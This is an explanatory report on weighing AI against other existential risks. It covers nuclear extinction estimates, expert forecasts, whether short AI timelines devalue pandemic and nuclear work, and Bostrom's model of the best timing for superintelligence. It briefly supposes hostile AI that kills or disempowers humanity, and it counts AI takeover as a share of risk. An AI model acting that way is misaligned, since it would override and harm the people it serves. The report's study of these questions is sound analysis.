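The calculation takes the geometric mean of two estimates, which is the square root of their product. The lower estimate, about 6 in 100 trillion, comes from fitting many statistical distributions to the death tolls of past wars. The higher one, about 6 in 10 billion, comes from a model of nuclear war and the famine that would follow it. A simple average would be about 47 times as high as the geometric mean, because it stays close to the larger number.

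Estimates of extinction risk based on past wars depend heavily on the assumed distribution of death tolls, because no recorded war has come close to killing everyone. One estimate used a power law, in which the chance of a larger war falls fairly slowly as the death toll rises, and gave any new war a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing at least eight billion people. *Can a war cause human extinction?* responds that the chance of very large wars usually falls faster than a power law predicts, and recommends a more flexible distribution.

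Critics of the lowest estimates reply that most of the risk probably comes from the chance that the model is wrong. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks used models that gave almost no chance of the losses they later suffered. If there is a 90% chance that the true yearly risk is practically zero and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100,000, the right figure to use in a decision is 1 in a million, even if the main model puts the risk far lower.

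The writer answers that uncertainty about a process doesn't by itself make an extreme outcome likely, and that a model should get less weight if its predictions conflict with the record of past wars. This is a fair warning against giving every alarming model the same weight, but the record contains no war between states with large nuclear arsenals. The famine model also assumes that a severe food shortage would cause extinction with a probability of one in a million, because mammal species typically last about a million years. This assumption is weak because that lifespan reflects ordinary conditions rather than famine.

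The critics' case against an estimate of a few in a trillion is therefore strong, but it doesn't support Ord's figure either. Their more important objection is that the estimate counts only direct causes. In a comment on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, one reader puts the extinction risk from nuclear weapons alone well below 0.1%, but adds that they could contribute to extinction in a war that also involved biological weapons and AI. Others argue that a nuclear war could decide which government builds the first superintelligence, and so whether a permanent dictatorship follows. Counting only direct causes excludes these indirect effects, so it can make nuclear risk look negligible and leaves out most of AI's influence.

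### A survey question that would measure the net effect

The Forecasting Research Institute came closest to asking about the net effect in a survey in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts for a world in which AI progresses slowly until 2030 and one in which it progresses rapidly. AI is a capable assistant in the slow world, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

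The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% in the slow world and 10% in the rapid one. For a catastrophe from any cause, the median in the rapid world was 15%. Experts attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI in the slow world, which implies a total of roughly 7%. Rapid progress would then raise total risk by about 8 points, while the risk unrelated to AI would be about 5% in both worlds. This inference is rough, because a calculation from medians may not match what any individual expert believes.

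If the inference is right, the experts expect rapid progress to raise total risk and to prevent few catastrophes. The inference still doesn't separate the risk of AI takeover from the risk of AI-assisted wars and pandemics. The experts also disagreed about which catastrophes are related to AI. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it, while others treated the remaining dangers as largely separate.

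It would be better to drop the word "related" and ask each forecaster for the total existential risk by 2100 in two worlds that are identical today. In the first, AI development continues as the forecaster expects. In the second, an effective worldwide agreement keeps AI at its present level. The forecaster would also say how much of each total comes from AI takeover. If AI at its present level neither caused nor prevented anything, someone with the beliefs in the invented example would answer 6% for the first world, including 3% from takeover, and 2.4% for the second, with none from takeover. Subtracting takeover from each total leaves 3% and 2.4%, so the net effect of further AI development is to raise the other risks by 0.6 percentage points.

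The question has to specify why AI stops improving. If forecasters were only told to "assume that AI progresses slowly", some would imagine that a war or an economic collapse had slowed it and give a higher risk for that reason. Researchers should also calculate the difference between each forecaster's two estimates before taking the median, since the difference between two medians can be misleading.

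The answers would still be opinions, and they would not be independent. Aird warns that many people who publish such estimates have seen one another's figures and discussed them at length. An effect of 0.6 points would also disappear if forecasters rounded to the nearest few per cent. A survey could more reliably show how many informed people expect AI to lower the other risks, and which risks they have in mind. If it also included questions about smaller events in the next few years, such as an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, researchers could eventually check the forecasts for the actual world, but not those for a world in which AI had stopped.

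## Whether work on other risks loses value if transformative AI is near

Funders and researchers have to divide their effort between AI and other existential risks without knowing how AI will change those risks. Some think that if transformative AI is only a few years away, work on pandemics, nuclear weapons or asteroids has already lost most of its value.

### The case for dropping other work

If AI transforms the world in five years, there are only five years in which a pandemic or a nuclear war could happen first. Afterwards, aligned AI may protect people from these dangers far better than today's projects to reduce them could. Hostile AI may instead kill or disempower everyone, and the projects will have made no difference. A project that needs ten years will finish too late in either case.

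In *Longtermists should work on AI*, Campos and Ace argue that no danger besides AI is likely to cause extinction in the next few decades, partly because about 1,000 survivors might be enough to repopulate the Earth. They conclude that even most biologists who care mainly about the distant future should switch to AI. A reader taking part in a forecasting tournament on existential risks replied that the chance of extinction from biological causes by 2045 was well above 1 in 10,000.

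Rethink Priorities examines a further argument in *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless*. The argument is that AI may change politics, technology and the economy so unpredictably that today's plans will soon be obsolete, and that people should therefore save their money until they can see what the new world needs.

### Five years of exposure compared with fifty

Ord's estimate of the existential risk from engineered pandemics, about 0.034% a year, adds up to 1.7% over 50 years but 0.17% over five. If transformative AI is five years away instead of 50, there is about a tenth as much pandemic risk for this work to reduce before the AI arrives.

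This assumes the yearly risk stays the same. If AI multiplied it by five, the risk over five years would be 0.84%, half the 50-year figure. The factor of five comes from experts' forecasts of epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, which are far smaller than an existential catastrophe. AI might multiply the risk of the worst pandemics by much less than five, or by more.

If transformative AI is near, slow projects lose much more of their value than quick ones. The table shows by how many percentage points a project would lower existential risk if it cut the yearly risk from engineered pandemics by a tenth from the day it was ready until transformative AI arrived.

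| Project ready | AI in 50 years | AI in 5 years | AI in 5 years, with five times the yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.17 | 0.017 | 0.084 |
| In 3 years | 0.16 | 0.007 | 0.034 |
| In 10 years | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

By Thorstad's reasoning, each percentage point of existential risk reduction could be worth more if transformative AI is near, but only if AI would end the period of high risk.

### Why other work may keep its value

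AI can make existing projects more useful by removing an obstacle that used to stop attackers. Rethink Priorities gives the example of restricting the ingredients for biological weapons. This achieves little while most would-be attackers don't know how to use the ingredients, but it matters much more once AI supplies that knowledge.

A disaster that humanity survives could still make the arrival of AI more dangerous. A war between great powers would make it harder for them to agree on safety rules and might push each to build AI recklessly. A reader commenting on *Near-term focus, robustness, and flow-through effects* suggests that a nuclear war could also lead people to give AI worse values. As an invented example, suppose a great-power war has a 5% chance of happening before AI arrives and would raise the existential risk from AI from 10% to 20%. That chance of war would add half a percentage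 point to total risk, about three times the 0.17% from engineered pandemics over five years.

Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. *Preparing despite uncertainty* cites a Metaculus forecast for AGI with a median date of July 2033 and a long tail of later dates. In July 2026, the site's question about the first general AI system had a median of October 2032, which leaves an even chance that it comes later. If transformative AI were equally likely to arrive in five years or in fifty, the expected risk from engineered pandemics before it arrived would be 0.93% at Ord's rate, more than half the risk over the full 50 years.

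Even aligned AI might not remove the other risks, because governments might not accept its advice and some attacks may have no defence. Hostile AI would make work on those risks pointless only if it appeared. If the chance of that is 1 in 10, as Ord estimates, the work would keep nine-tenths of its expected value.

Rethink Priorities argues against postponing work on other risks because a field without funding loses its experts, and because people often misjudge how completely a technology will change the world. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government, but none of these happened. Uncertainty about the future is also a reason to doubt today's AI safety projects, since many of them might not apply to later systems.

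These replies show that other work keeps some value, but a funder also needs to know whether AI work is worth more than that other work. Several readers raised this objection, and Rethink Priorities answered that it had deliberately left the comparison out. If transformative AI arrives within five years, most of Ord's 10% risk from AI could fall in or soon after that period. The full 10% is about twelve times the 0.84% risk from engineered pandemics at the higher rate. AI work would then deserve priority if an extra researcher could reduce either risk by the same proportion. Someone who has spent 20 years on nuclear policy may still achieve more by staying in that field.

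### What a year's delay would do

Governments might also be able to delay AI. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, compares the AI risk that a year's delay would remove with the other risks that would build up during that year. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that researchers would need about 50 years to solve alignment. Each year of delay would therefore remove about one percentage point of AI risk.

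By Ord's estimates, natural hazards, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together add only about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year, over 300 times less. McAleese finds that other new technologies pose the larger danger. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and other human-caused risks total about 8% a century.

If the risk from new technologies built up evenly, delaying AI by a year would add about 0.09 percentage points of risk in all, or 0.23 if AI had made engineered pandemics five times as likely. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research would remove one point of AI risk, so delay still looks better on his numbers. But nobody has measured the true value. If it were only 0.1 points, delay would raise total risk in the scenario where AI had made pandemics more likely.

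The risk may not build up evenly either. McAleese treats each dangerous technology as a transition risk, so the danger added by a delay depends on whether one of them arrives during it. Some people would therefore prefer to build superintelligence first and use it to manage the others, but hurrying would leave less time for alignment. He also notes that reducing the other risks would allow humanity to delay AI more safely. Pandemic defences would then have value beyond the deaths they prevent directly, because they would make it safer to spend more time on alignment research.

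### Bostrom's case for speed followed by a pause

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the interests of people alive now. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He assumes that the average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately would therefore raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it would kill everyone was below about 97%.

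Waiting can be better still if the technology is becoming safer. Let *p* be the risk of a fatal launch today and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after it. The delay that gives people the longest average life is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. For an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives these delays:

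| Yearly fall in the risk from AI | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

A long wait before deploying advanced AI is pointless if safety research progresses very slowly and unnecessary if it progresses very fast. Bostrom expects this progress to be fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to matter, because they can then test the system itself. He therefore argues that developers should reach that capability quickly and then pause before deploying it fully, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. It would be shorter if systems close to AGI had already made the world more dangerous, for example by spreading biological weapons or provoking a war.

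The other existential risks hardly affect this calculation. Even at the higher rate of 0.17% a year, engineered pandemics would add little to the ordinary death rate of 2.5% and shorten the delay only from 9.4 to 8.9 years. Nearly all the urgency comes from disease and ageing, so Bostrom's argument for speed is little help in deciding whether pandemic or nuclear work is worth funding.

In his model, Bostrom counts extinction only as the deaths of people now alive, which makes a gamble with human survival look much more attractive than it would to someone who also valued future generations. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" questions, including the moral status of digital minds. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as developers moving to less careful countries or governments exempting secret military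 projects.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, replies that the disclaimer isn't enough, because policymakers may act on the paper anyway. He objects that the paper leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. He also thinks most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk.

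Häggström cites no survey for his guess about what people would accept, and Bostrom does test a version of the model in which people are risk-averse. But the objection about consent holds whatever a survey might find, because a patient chooses whether to have surgery, whereas a company that launches superintelligence chooses for everyone.

### Speeding up protective technology

McAleese recommends differential technological development, or slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. Defensive acceleration (def/acc) focuses on speeding up the protective ones.

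*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), written for the research organization Forethought, applies the idea to AI itself. It describes three groups of tools that people could develop sooner.

| Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|
| Better judgement | Forecasting systems, fact-checkers, help with moral questions |
| Better coordination | Negotiation tools, treaty verification, monitoring that protects privacy |
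| Protection against specific risks | Automated AI safety research, stronger information security, detection of new pathogens |

Small gains in speed could matter if AI is advancing quickly. If a defence would be ready three months after the attack it is meant to stop, finishing it four months sooner would have it ready in time. Developers could gain that time by collecting training data, designing performance tests or persuading AI companies to reserve computing power for the work. The tools could also do harm. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that better coordination might help a small group seize power, or let one side make threats it could not take back.

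Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) says that speeding up good tools is usually easier than slowing down bad ones, because one team can build a useful tool without anyone's permission, but if one company abandons a dangerous project, another can take it over. Work on a good tool may still be wasted if a company would have built the same tool anyway, or if the next AI model makes it obsolete. The best projects to work on are therefore tools with few paying customers, and work that depends on people or on slow biological experiments.

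Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also advise people to plan for a world in which machine reasoning is cheap and abundant. People could postpone work that AI will soon do cheaply. A contact-tracing app could give each user advice based on detailed information about their own exposure, which would take too much human labour today. Negotiators could explore a huge range of possible agreements and how different coalitions would react to each. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that around 30% of people working on existential risk should already be concentrating on such tools, though this figure is a judgement rather than a calculation.

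### Which projects can wait

Rethink Priorities suggests asking how many kinds of progress a project needs, whether AI is good at each, and whether opponents could use AI too. AI may invent a drug, but patients won't benefit if governments refuse to pay for it. Work against malaria has no opponents using AI, but both sides in a political dispute can use it. How long a project takes also matters, because a quick one can do good before AI changes the situation.

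The table applies these questions to some examples. The times are rough guesses.

| Project | Time until it helps | Could AI do it later? | Value if transformative AI is five years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal checks on buyers of synthetic DNA | 1–3 years | AI can check orders, but legislators must pass the law | Higher each year if AI helps attackers |
| Rules for confirming missile warnings | 1–3 years | Military leaders would still have to agree | Higher each year if armed forces adopt AI quickly |
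| Air and wastewater sampling for new pathogens | 2–5 years | AI can analyse samples, but people must install the equipment | Substantial if work starts now |
| Deep cuts in nuclear arsenals | 10 years or more | Governments would still have to agree | Low, unless the talks ease tensions sooner |
| Searches of old telescope images for asteroids | Usually decades, because impacts are rare | Yes, probably at low cost | Low, so most of the work can wait |
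| A settlement independent of Earth | Probably centuries | AI and robots might do much of it | Very low |

Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive is a reason to keep some slow projects going. Deep cuts in nuclear arsenals would be valuable if it took 30 years to arrive, but they would take a decade to negotiate, so talks can't start at the last moment. A few slow projects could also influence the arrival of AI. For example, governments that had learned to inspect one another's weapons might find it easier to inspect one another's data centres.

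### What funders and advisers have decided

In 2025, the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to AGI (*We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). It thought AI companies could plausibly develop AGI within a decade, and noted how little work people had done to reduce the risks. It kept its existing material on other problems available.

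Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, is expanding its work on both AI and biosecurity. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it says forecasts that powerful AI will arrive soon look increasingly correct. It also argues that money is worth more now than in two years because organizations need time to hire and plan. In a call for biosecurity proposals due by 11 May 2026, it warned that AI could make it easier for attackers to develop new biological weapons.

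This funder sees the prospect of powerful AI as a reason to spend more on biosecurity, and sooner. The same reasoning would support quick work on nuclear warning systems if AI made false alarms or hasty decisions more likely. It supports work on asteroids and supervolcanoes much less, since AI does not make impacts or eruptions more frequent and very few are likely in the next five years.
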